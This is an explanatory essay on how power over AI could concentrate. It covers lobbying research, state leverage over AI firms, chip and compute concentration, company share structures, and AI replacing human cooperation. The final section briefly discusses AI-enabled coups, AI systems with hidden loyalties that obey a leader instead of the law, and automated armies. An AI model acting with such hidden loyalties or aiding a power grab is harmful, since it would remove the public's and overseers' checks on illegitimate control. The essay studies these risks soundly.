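*How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) argues that centralised organisations are good at spreading known technology but poor at pioneering, which may also cause them to fall behind. The Soviet Union grew quickly while copying established industrial methods. It then tried to build its own Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, near Moscow, with officials directing the research, and failed to keep up in computing. Japan's closely coordinated car industry was 17 percent more productive per worker than America's by 1980, largely because it refined Western designs. But American start-ups led the move to software, after antitrust cases had weakened IBM's and AT&T's control of their markets.

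Independent backers give an unusual idea more chances of being funded. If each backer has a 10 percent chance of accepting it, the idea has a 10 percent chance of being funded with a single planner and an 88 percent chance with 20 independent investors. Frey fears that AI policy is moving the wrong way, as China tightens party control and a few large companies dominate the American industry.

Frey's history doesn't show that central control always prevents innovation. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bomb, both under central direction and with a clear goal. Frey also argues that language models default to the consensus in their training data, but this argument is now much weaker because AI systems have since made original discoveries in mathematics.

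A company with enough AI systems doing research could run thousands of experiments at once and so gain some of the variety that used to require many firms. But it would still have to choose which results to pursue, and 20 copies of one model would judge them less independently than 20 investors would. If every copy rejects an unusual idea, that idea has no better chance than it would with a single planner.

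Poor innovation also restrains an organisation only if rivals can overtake it. A company that innovates poorly in a competitive market may lose its customers within a few years. A government that uses existing AI to tax and police its population could stagnate for decades without losing control.

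## How companies and governments gain influence over each other

American companies spend little on politics considering how much the government can do for them, and the largest firms dominate lobbying less than they dominate business. But firms tend to lobby more after they merge, and those that hire former officials win more government contracts. Governments also have strong leverage over companies, and in 2025 and 2026 the American government used it openly on AI developers.

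### Zingales's loop

*Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) describes how money and political power can each help a firm gain more of the other. A firm with market power earns profits that competition would otherwise erode. It uses some of those profits to gain political influence, then uses that influence to keep rivals out, which protects its profits. Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence.

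The English East India Company got its monopoly from the state and then used its wealth to keep it. It received a 15-year trading monopoly in 1600. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the company's shareholders bought into the rival and forced a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million and had its monopoly renewed. It kept part of the monopoly until 1833 through lobbying and bribes.

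Zingales argues that market power increases a firm's ability to gain influence. Because bribery is illegal, firms often rely on an unspoken promise of a good job later. An official will value that promise only if the firm is likely to survive, and market power makes survival more likely. During the 2008 financial crisis, a future job at Citigroup, which might have collapsed, was worth less than one at JPMorgan Chase. Market power also increases a firm's need for influence, since a very profitable firm has more to lose if politicians turn against it.

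The loop works only if three things happen. First, firms with market power must earn more than competition would allow. How much more they earn is uncertain because the evidence on markups is disputed. Second, market power must give firms influence they would not otherwise have had. Third, that influence must lead officials to make decisions that keep competitors out.

Even a working loop can be weak. Suppose each extra dollar of profit gives a firm enough influence to secure another g dollars. If g is below 1, an initial gain of one dollar grows to

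1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

If g is 0.2, a gain of $1 million grows to $1.25 million and stops there. If g is 0.9, it grows to $10 million. If g is 1 or more, it keeps growing until something else, such as a court or an election, stops it. Researchers have studied parts of the loop, but their results together do not provide an estimate of g.

### Who lobbies

McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, compiled records of US federal lobbying by 42,066 organisations from 1999 to 2017. The top 1 percent, about 420 organisations, accounted for 54 percent of the spending, yet the HHI, a measure of concentration, was only 16 out of a possible 10,000. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, spent the most, at almost $1 billion. The National Association of Realtors, which represents estate agents, came next with $468 million. The top spenders changed little. Over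 the 19 years, only 239 organisations made the yearly top 100, out of a possible 1,900 if the list had changed completely each year.

The largest companies are often not the largest lobbyists. On average, only 39 of the top 100 lobbying organisations, excluding associations, were among the 100 American companies with the most revenue. Lobbying was no more concentrated in sectors where business was more concentrated, and if anything was less so. Larger firms spent more on lobbying, but it took up a smaller share of their revenue.

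These figures count organisations separately even when they ask for the same thing, as several financial lobbies did before Congress passed a major banking law in 2010. McCarty and Shahshahani think this matters little, because most bills attract only one or two interest groups. An article in The Sling objects that lobbying records leave out other ways to gain influence, such as paying for academic research or lawsuits.

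There is good evidence that companies also gain hidden influence through charities they fund. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) describes research on charities that receive grants from corporate foundations. A grant made a charity 76 percent more likely to comment on a proposed federal rule that the donor company also commented on, and the two comments tended to use similar language. An official reading them might not know that the company's foundation had funded the charity.

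### Lobbying after mergers

If lobbying rises less than proportionally with revenue, mergers should reduce it. For example, if lobbying is proportional to the square root of revenue, two equal firms that each spend $1 million would spend $1.41 million after merging, down from a combined $2 million. ITIF's *Oops It Turns Out Aggressive Antitrust Would Increase Business Lobbying* (2023) found that mergers do reduce lobbying on average.

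Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, expected the opposite, because competing firms pass on to their customers part of what they gain from favourable rules. In their model, customers pay

P = A + R − Q

where A is the strength of demand, Q the quantity sold and R the help that firms get from regulation, such as a tariff on a foreign rival. Let A be 11 and the cost of each unit 1. Raising R from 0 to 1 increases the combined profit of two competing firms from 22.2 to 26.9, a gain of 4.7. If the two merge into a monopoly, the same favour raises profit from 25 to 30.25, a gain of 5.25, so they have more reason to lobby for it.

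To test whether mergers increase lobbying, Cowgill and colleagues compared the combined lobbying spending of merging firms before and after each merger, using firms that did not merge as a control group. In a second test, they used economy-wide waves of mergers, which affect some kinds of firm more than others. The average merger raised lobbying spending by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or about 15 to 35 percent. The increase was larger when the firms were big or came from the same industry. Spending did not rise noticeably in the six months before a merger, so the firms were probably not just seeking approval for the deal. The evidence that mergers also raise campaign contributions was weaker.

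Cowgill and colleagues' two tests agree, which makes their result fairly convincing, although a firm that expects a new law might decide both to merge and to lobby more. But the extra lobbying is small. Their main estimate is about $140,000 a year at merging firms whose combined revenue averaged about $6 billion, or roughly 2 cents for every $1,000 of revenue. Most companies in their data never lobbied.

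### Why companies spend so little

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics when so much was at stake. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) revisited his question with newer figures. Defence firms and their staff gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. By one estimate, $192,000 in contributions from the sugar industry saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years, or about $26,000 for every dollar given.

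If such returns were normal, nearly every large company would donate. But 40 percent of the 500 largest had no political action committee (PAC), the legal means for a company's staff and shareholders to fund candidates. Only 4 percent of PAC contributions to candidates for Congress were at or near the legal limit.

Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that campaign contributions buy very little influence. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of votes in Congress and found that about three quarters of the estimates showed either no significant effect or the opposite of the expected one. They also tracked House members from 1978 to 1994 and found that members did not vote with the Chamber of Commerce more often when they received more corporate money. Most campaign money came from individuals. Ansolabehere and colleagues think these donors give much as they would to a charity, because they care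 about the cause.

Zingales suggests instead that companies can win without spending much because their opponents are disorganised. The sugar subsidy cost consumers about $1.1 billion a year, or roughly $4 per American, so hardly anyone had a reason to fight it.

A politician may also give in to a company because it could fund a challenger, even if it never does. In that case, no payment appears in the records. Bombardini and Trebbi make a version of this argument, as does Zingales. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because a very powerful company and a powerless one might both spend little.

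Corporate political spending looks small partly because researchers have counted it too narrowly. For large American companies in 2015 and 2016, Bombardini and Trebbi added up campaign contributions, lobbying, politically motivated charity, links to former officials and the value to politicians of employees' votes. The total averaged about $7 million per company, or 0.05 percent of revenue. That is far less than companies spend on research or advertising, but close to the median chief executive's pay of $9.9 million.

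Employees' votes were the largest item, at an estimated $145.60 per American employee. A company with 100,000 American workers therefore has about $14.6 million worth of influence before it spends anything. If it replaced half of them with AI, it would lose half of that influence and might have to rely more on money.

### What influence gets

Votes in Congress may not show the results of companies' influence, since companies often want something narrower, such as winning a contract or avoiding an investigation. Zingales cites a study in which regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to take action against banks that lobbied. Bombardini and Trebbi review research which found that when a company hires an official from a federal agency, the number and value of the contracts it wins from that agency both nearly double in the following year.

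*Corporate Political Spending* (2012), a paper by the consultancy Sonecon, cites estimates of $6 to $20 in tax benefits and $24 to $44 in extra income for each dollar spent on lobbying. Those figures probably overstate the effect, because companies lobby hardest when they have the most to gain.

Extra contracts and lighter enforcement help a firm but do not necessarily keep rivals out. Google is Zingales's best modern example of protected market power. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, concluded that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, but the commissioners unanimously dropped the case. Between 2009 and 2015, employees of Google and associated organisations visited the White House 427 times.

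The visits don't prove that influence ended the case. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that its search monopoly was illegal. If influence did protect Google, it only delayed that ruling by about a decade.

### The state's leverage over companies

AIER, a free-market research institute, objects that Zingales overlooks the possibility that governments could take control of companies without formally owning them. A government can make a company's business depend on official approval by writing the rules, buying its products, suing it, withholding export licences or taking a stake in it.

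Zingales does worry about states that are too strong. He thinks the ideal state can enforce property rights but can't easily seize what firms earn. States that are too strong or too weak produce similar results. If the state is too strong, rulers hand profitable businesses to their friends, as Suharto did in Indonesia. Rich businessmen control the government when it is too weak, as Zingales says happened in Russia under Boris Yeltsin. Russia then became the first kind of state under Vladimir Putin, and the businessmen who had gained from the state's weakness had little protection.

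American officials have recently used several of these methods together. Besides taking the Intel stake and the US Steel golden share, they agreed in August 2025 to give Nvidia and its rival AMD export licences in return for 15 percent of the companies' revenue from certain chip sales to China. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that export controls and industrial policy matter more than antitrust for the inputs to AI, because foreign firms and governments control the most concentrated inputs.

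Antitrust suits also give officials leverage over companies, but judges limit it. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025.

### Rivals and partners

The political scientist Bremmer argues in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that a few technology companies now hold powers that used to belong to states. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Elon Musk's SpaceX kept the country online with its Starlink satellites. Musk later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships, and the Pentagon could not change that decision.

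States have since pushed back with export bans, subsidies and new laws. Companies that relied on open world markets, such as Apple, have suffered, while those close to the American government, such as Microsoft and the defence software company Palantir, have thrived. In China, technology companies serve the aims of the Communist Party. Bremmer therefore now fears a fusion of states and companies more than a contest between them.

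Musk's relationship with Donald Trump shows both the fusion of corporate and government power and its limits. Bombardini and Trebbi put Musk's spending on the 2024 election at about $288 million, equal to 0.25 percent of the revenue of Tesla and SpaceX. Trump then gave Musk wide authority over federal staff and agencies. But the two fell out in June 2025, and Trump threatened to end the government's contracts with Musk's companies. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them vital, so the government still needed the company's rockets after Musk lost Trump's favour.

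### AI companies' money and contracts

Some AI companies, executives and investors now spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a group whose funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It wants a single set of light national rules for AI instead of different laws in each state. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

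Most companies that both lobby and donate spend more on lobbying, according to Cowgill and colleagues. AI money has instead gone more to elections. OpenAI, for example, spent less than $2 million on federal lobbying in 2024. Election spending can also work as a public threat. The first target that Leading the Future named was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. Whether or not the campaign against him succeeded, other legislators could see that they might be targeted for sponsoring a similar law. But AI companies disagree about regulation, so the two groups' spending partly cancels out.

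Defence contracts, in turn, give the government leverage over companies. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. In early 2026 it demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at almost the same time.

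The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Anthropic argued that AI was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not adequately limit surveillance. The label threatened much more than a $200 million contract, because other companies that sell to the Pentagon might also have had to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's measures.

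### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so companies may have to choose their auditors before they know what the standards require.

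A voluntary deal is quicker to make than a law and easier to change as the technology develops. It also lets companies shape the details and perhaps avoid stricter rules. But a company can break its promise without breaking the law. The government could still punish the company by withholding contracts or export licences, but the penalty would depend on the company's standing with the president. An auditor that a company chooses and pays also has a reason not to upset its client.

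### The dispute over Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law for the leading developers that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The law would let the government block risky training, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

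The argument for such a law is that only a government can make all the companies slow down together. A company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that don't, and an agreement among the companies might break antitrust law. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has turned regulation to its own advantage. He had accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025, arguing that the state laws it encouraged were hurting start-ups. Compliance costs, like other fixed costs, do often burden small firms more than large ones.

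How far the charge applies depends on which companies the law covers. If it covers only the most advanced models, most start-ups would pay nothing, and the leading companies, including Anthropic, would bear the cost. The companies most at risk would be those just behind them, which would face the full cost as soon as they caught up. A waiting period would delay every American developer by about the same amount, but could let a foreign rival gain up to three months. This doesn't suggest that Anthropic would easily benefit, though it could if officials based the standards on methods it already uses.

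Officials with the power to block training could use it to stop a dangerous project, but they could also use it to punish a company that refused a government request, as Anthropic did in early 2026. A law could reduce that risk by defining in advance what counts as dangerous, requiring officials to publish their reasons, and letting companies appeal quickly to a court. Without such limits, a rule meant to restrain AI companies could make them more obedient to the president.

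### Checking each other or merging

The American evidence so far is mixed. Google lost in court despite its access to the White House, and Anthropic won at least temporary protection after defying the Pentagon. In both cases, much of the check on power came from judges, whose jobs depended on neither the company nor the government. Officials have more discretion over contracts and export licences, so a merger of state and company power would probably appear there first.

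Researchers could test whether contracts follow political support by comparing companies with similar products and prices before and after their owners donate to the winning side or fall out with it. The accord will provide another test if auditors find similar failures at a company the president likes and at one the president doesn't. Equal treatment would suggest that the government is still acting as a check. If only the second company faced consequences, the government would be using safety rules to reward loyalty.

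## Who controls the chips, data centres and models

One or two companies dominate several of the early steps in making AI, but the market for AI models is much more open. Five American companies own most of the world's compute, the processing power used to train and run models, and their share has been rising. Control within an AI company can be even more concentrated, because special shares let founders outvote investors who own far more of the business.

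### From chip-making machines to applications

Engineers use specialised software to design an AI chip. A factory then prints the design on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Advanced packaging joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it running. Cloud companies put the finished chips in data centres and rent them out. Developers train and run models on the chips, and other firms build applications on the models.

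Akimitsu measured the concentration of most of these layers with the HHI, the sum of squared market shares, using figures available in July 2026. American regulators call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800.

| Layer | Leading firms | Share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced chip fabrication | TSMC | 92% (all firms in Taiwan) | n/a |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
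| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | 86% | n/a |
| Chip design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | 74% (together) | 2,030 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% (together) | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | About a dozen providers | 19% (largest firm) | 1,150 |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises towards the raw inputs. It is very high among the minerals used in chips and data centres. China produces 99 percent of the world's newly refined gallium, a metal used in chips, which gives an HHI of 9,804.

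The figures come from official statistics, industry bodies and market research firms, and Akimitsu labels each by how directly it measures concentration. Some are based on little more than a single market share. The packaging figure is 90² = 8,100 because Akimitsu squares only the shares that a source lists separately, and the true value is at most 100 points higher. The memory figure is more informative because it matches three shares of about 57, 22 and 21 percent (3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174). Taiwan's 92 percent comes from a 2021 report, published before TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona.

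The rise in concentration isn't smooth either. Five firms have 70 percent of the wider market for chip-making equipment, and if they split that share equally, the market's HHI could be as low as 980. The unit being counted also changes along the chain, from firms to countries. Several Chinese companies produce gallium, so counting China as one supplier makes sense when analysing an export ban but less sense when analysing everyday pricing. Models also look concentrated when counted by country. Chinese organisations released 48 percent of the frontier models in Akimitsu's 2025 data and American organisations released 41 percent, which implies an HHI of just over 4,000, compared with about 490 when counted by developer.

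The figure for model use is the weakest. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers reach many models through one account, so it leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly. The developer figure of 490 is also flawed because it counts a model that hardly anyone uses the same as one with hundreds of millions of users. The market for models is therefore probably more concentrated than either figure suggests, though less concentrated than packaging or lithography.

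*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) instead counts the links between suppliers and customers. Hardware is again the most concentrated part of the chain, with an HHI of 540, followed by models at 360. These numbers are much lower because a link to a tiny supplier counts as much as a link to Nvidia.

Akimitsu's index covers the layers up to models but not applications, which seem to be the most open layer. Tens of thousands of new digital products launch each year, and many of their makers can switch between models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sell applications, so an application company may be buying its most important input from a competitor.

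### Who has the compute

The leading developers don't yet use most of the world's AI compute. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI calls its estimates tentative.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use (millions) | Approximate share of world total |
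|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | just under 2 | 12% |
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 11% |
| Anthropic | 1 or more | 6% or more |
| Meta's AI lab | 0.8 | 5% |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 | 4% |

The number of chips running depends on how long buyers take to install new ones. If they take six months rather than three, only about 12 million were running, and OpenAI's share was about 14 percent. Much of the rest of the world's compute goes to smaller developers, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and systems that choose which posts and adverts people see.

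Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that cloud partners own virtually all the compute OpenAI and Anthropic use. Anthropic has also rented a whole data centre from xAI, a rival. A developer of one of the world's best models can therefore depend on a competitor's machines.

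Figures by country are less complete. In May 2025, about 75 percent of the capacity in an Epoch AI dataset of large computing clusters was in the United States and 15 percent was in China, but the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total. It also counted capacity by location rather than by owner, and American companies own many data centres abroad.

### Investment and training costs

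Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI.

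The cost of training any one current model is harder to find. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, urges developers to publish how much compute they use for each model, which they know but don't share. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $78 million.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Research and development therefore took more than $4.4 billion in six months, though that pays for experiments and abandoned models as well as the models Anthropic releases.

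### How the leaders could pull away

Research costs are mostly fixed, so developers with the most customers have an advantage. A research budget of $10 billion a year is a sixth of revenue for a developer with $60 billion in sales, but five sixths for one with $12 billion.

Money may not be enough for a newcomer, because some inputs are scarce. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Developers also reserve capacity years ahead. Anthropic has commitments of roughly $800 billion, about twelve times its annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' growth. But these contracts are also risky, since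 a developer that loses customers may still have to pay for the chips.

If a developer's compute grows faster than the world's, its share compounds. With s as its share today, g as the factor by which its compute grows each year, and w as the same factor for the world,

share after t years = s × (g / w)^t

Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five. The result depends heavily on the growth rates. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates that the world's total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, the two companies would have just over half after five years. Their share might also grow more slowly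 because they would have to outbid Google, Meta and everyone else for a growing part of each year's chips.

Using AI to improve AI could widen a lead even if nobody hoards chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this as the core of Anthropic's business plan and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

Suppose one AI developer is four months behind the leader and follows the same path. If the amount of useful research an AI system can do doubles every year, the leader's system does 26 percent more than the follower's. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same lag means the leader's system does four times as much. The follower could still catch up by hiring the leader's staff, learning from published work or training on the leader's outputs. Research also needs compute for experiments, so having a better AI system would help less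 if progress were limited by a shortage of chips. Such a shortage would favour whoever had the most chips, which may not be the developer with the best model.

### Why the lead may not last

So far, developers have regularly overtaken one another. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis in late October 2026. Three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places. In Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, yet its revenue grew by 45 percent in those three months. The market is growing so fast that a company can get much bigger even while it falls behind its competitors.

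Prices for a given level of ability also fall quickly. Stanford's AI Index found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. This makes it hard to earn a monopoly profit from an old model. But developers can still charge high prices for the newest models, so one that stays ahead can keep charging extra for greater ability.

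Open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge, and many of the best ones are Chinese. In July 2026 they accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) describes a report in which the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American start-ups and large companies were adopting these models because they worked well and were cheap and easy to customise. The chairs cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as examples.

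The chairs see the models as a security risk and want to keep them out of federal contract work. But downloadable models have an advantage when it comes to limiting the concentration of power. A company with its own copy can keep using it without the developer's permission, and the developer can't raise the price or withdraw it.

An openly released model may not be the best one available, and the people who download it may not have the machines to run it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. A company that wants to run a large open-weight model usually has to rent chips, often from the same few cloud companies. Developers can also stop releasing new models openly, though they can't take back old ones.

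Personal computers spread computing power in the 1970s and 1980s because the machines became small and cheap. *All Watched Over*, an essay in favour of decentralised AI, points out that the most capable AI systems are instead getting bigger and more expensive. It also argues that law and politics could still spread access to them. Cheap older models already widen access to AI to some extent, but they give their users little bargaining power against someone with a far more capable system.

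### How governments use the bottlenecks

A dominant supplier can raise its price or refuse to sell. Refusing to sell is the bigger threat for minerals in AI hardware, because they make up such a small part of the final cost. If gallium accounted for 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, a tenfold increase in its price would add less than 1 percent to that cost. But without any gallium, the manufacturer couldn't make the chip.

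China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, though it suspended the ban in November 2025. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium refining, so China's dominance of its production has little to do with geology. Akimitsu notes that Western companies refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. They could add the equipment to recover it, but that would take years, and cheaper Chinese gallium has driven producers out of business before.

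The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, including chips made abroad with American technology, so it can control exports from Taiwanese factories it doesn't own. In January 2026 it loosened the rules for some chips, such as Nvidia's H200. Officials began to consider applications to sell them to China case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse. Sellers must meet conditions that include independent testing in the United States and checks on who can use the chips remotely, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

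Chinese developers could also get around the limits by renting chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also covers companies based in other countries under an American arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is based in one.

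The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 0.04% of OpenAI's 1.7 million. Operators can't avoid it by splitting the work between linked data centres. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

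The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters if the seller reports the deal. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian rival. The rule, which the government justifies on security grounds, could increase the share of compute that American companies own.

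The restrictions could slow the developers of open-weight models. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. The restrictions also give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, which would eventually weaken the American government's leverage.

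### Control inside the companies

Market shares don't show how many people direct each company, and at Anthropic the number is small. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes two special shares that carry power but no right to profits. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold one, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds the other and elects a majority of the board.

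The founders' ownership is far smaller than their voting power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares and that a separate block of 846.8 million shares is about 5 percent of the company, so the seven founders own roughly 10 percent. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, which would leave the group with about 2 percent of the company and the same 50.1 percent of the votes. Amazon and Google have large business ties to Anthropic but hold mainly non-voting shares, so their leverage comes more from the compute they supply.

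The structure does put some limits on the founders. If most of them can't agree, the votes attached to their special share are split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. The special share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust has no end date and gives outsiders a say over who runs the company. It has five seats, one of which was empty in October. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Public shareholders can do very little either way.

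Meta concentrates control in one person. Mark Zuckerberg owns nearly all of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. If Class B shares are a fraction f of the total, their part of the vote is

10f / (10f + 1 − f)

Class B shares make up roughly 13.5 percent of Meta's shares but carry about 61 percent of the votes. Zuckerberg can elect the whole board alone, whereas Anthropic's founders need to agree among themselves and can't choose most of the directors.

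Legal control of a company can still be limited by dependence on its staff, which doesn't appear in the share structure. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, which had the right to choose who ran OpenAI, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The directors couldn't run OpenAI without them, and Altman was back within five days.

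## How AI could reduce rulers' dependence on other people

Rulers and executives have always needed many people to carry out their decisions, and those people could sometimes refuse. If AI can do their work, whoever controls it may need the consent of far fewer people. Research on oil-rich countries supports part of this worry, mostly for states that are already autocracies. American job figures from late 2026 show little sign yet that employers can do without workers on a large scale.

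### The cooperation argument

80,000 Hours and several other groups have made versions of an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Large projects, such as running a state, fighting a war or operating a big company, have needed many people to cooperate.
2. Because they could withhold their cooperation, workers, soldiers, officials and taxpayers had leverage over whoever was in charge.
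3. AI may become able to do most of their work.
4. So whoever controls the AI will need fewer people's consent.

The Kapp Putsch in Germany is a good example of how rulers depend on other people's cooperation. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Workers went on a general strike, many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. Kapp gave up after four days. If software had been running the ministries, the payments and the power stations, and Kapp had controlled it, the strike would have mattered much less.

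Suppose a plan needs 30 organisations to go along with it, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing, which would stop it. The plan succeeds only 21 percent of the time (0.95³⁰). If AI cuts the number needed to five, it succeeds 77 percent of the time. In reality, people watch what others do before they decide, so needing many organisations is a less reliable safeguard than this calculation suggests.

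Workers who are needed do not always have leverage. The Black Death made workers scarce across Europe in the fourteenth century. Wages then rose and serfdom declined in much of western Europe, but in much of eastern Europe landlords later tied peasants more tightly to the land. To have leverage, workers also need to be able to leave or organise, and organised labour was weakening long before modern AI. Verfassungsblog (2025) puts union membership at 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States and 12 percent of workers in Britain.

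The conclusion also assumes that the AI obeys the people who control it, which developers can't yet guarantee, and that nobody else becomes indispensable, as OpenAI's staff were to its board in 2023. A ruler who replaces a million officials with AI may come to depend on a few thousand engineers, each with more leverage than any of the officials had. Power would still be more concentrated than before, but the ruler would have to share it with the engineers.

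### Power grabs

A power grab is an attempt by a person or small group to take control of a state or other institution illegitimately. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove one of the main obstacles to a power grab, the need to win over enough soldiers and officials. They worry about AI systems that obey a leader instead of the law, systems with hidden loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable models.

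*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about the dangers of very fast technological progress, argues that even existing dictators rely on supporters who can switch sides, but that an automated army and police force might never do so.

Copies of one AI system could be a worse safeguard than people, even if each copy were as likely to refuse as a person. If copies of the same model did the work of all 30 organisations in the example, they would probably all refuse or all comply, and the plan would succeed about 95 percent of the time. But if developers could train the model to refuse illegal orders reliably, none of the copies would carry them out. The safeguard would then depend largely on who supervised the training and whether outsiders could check it.

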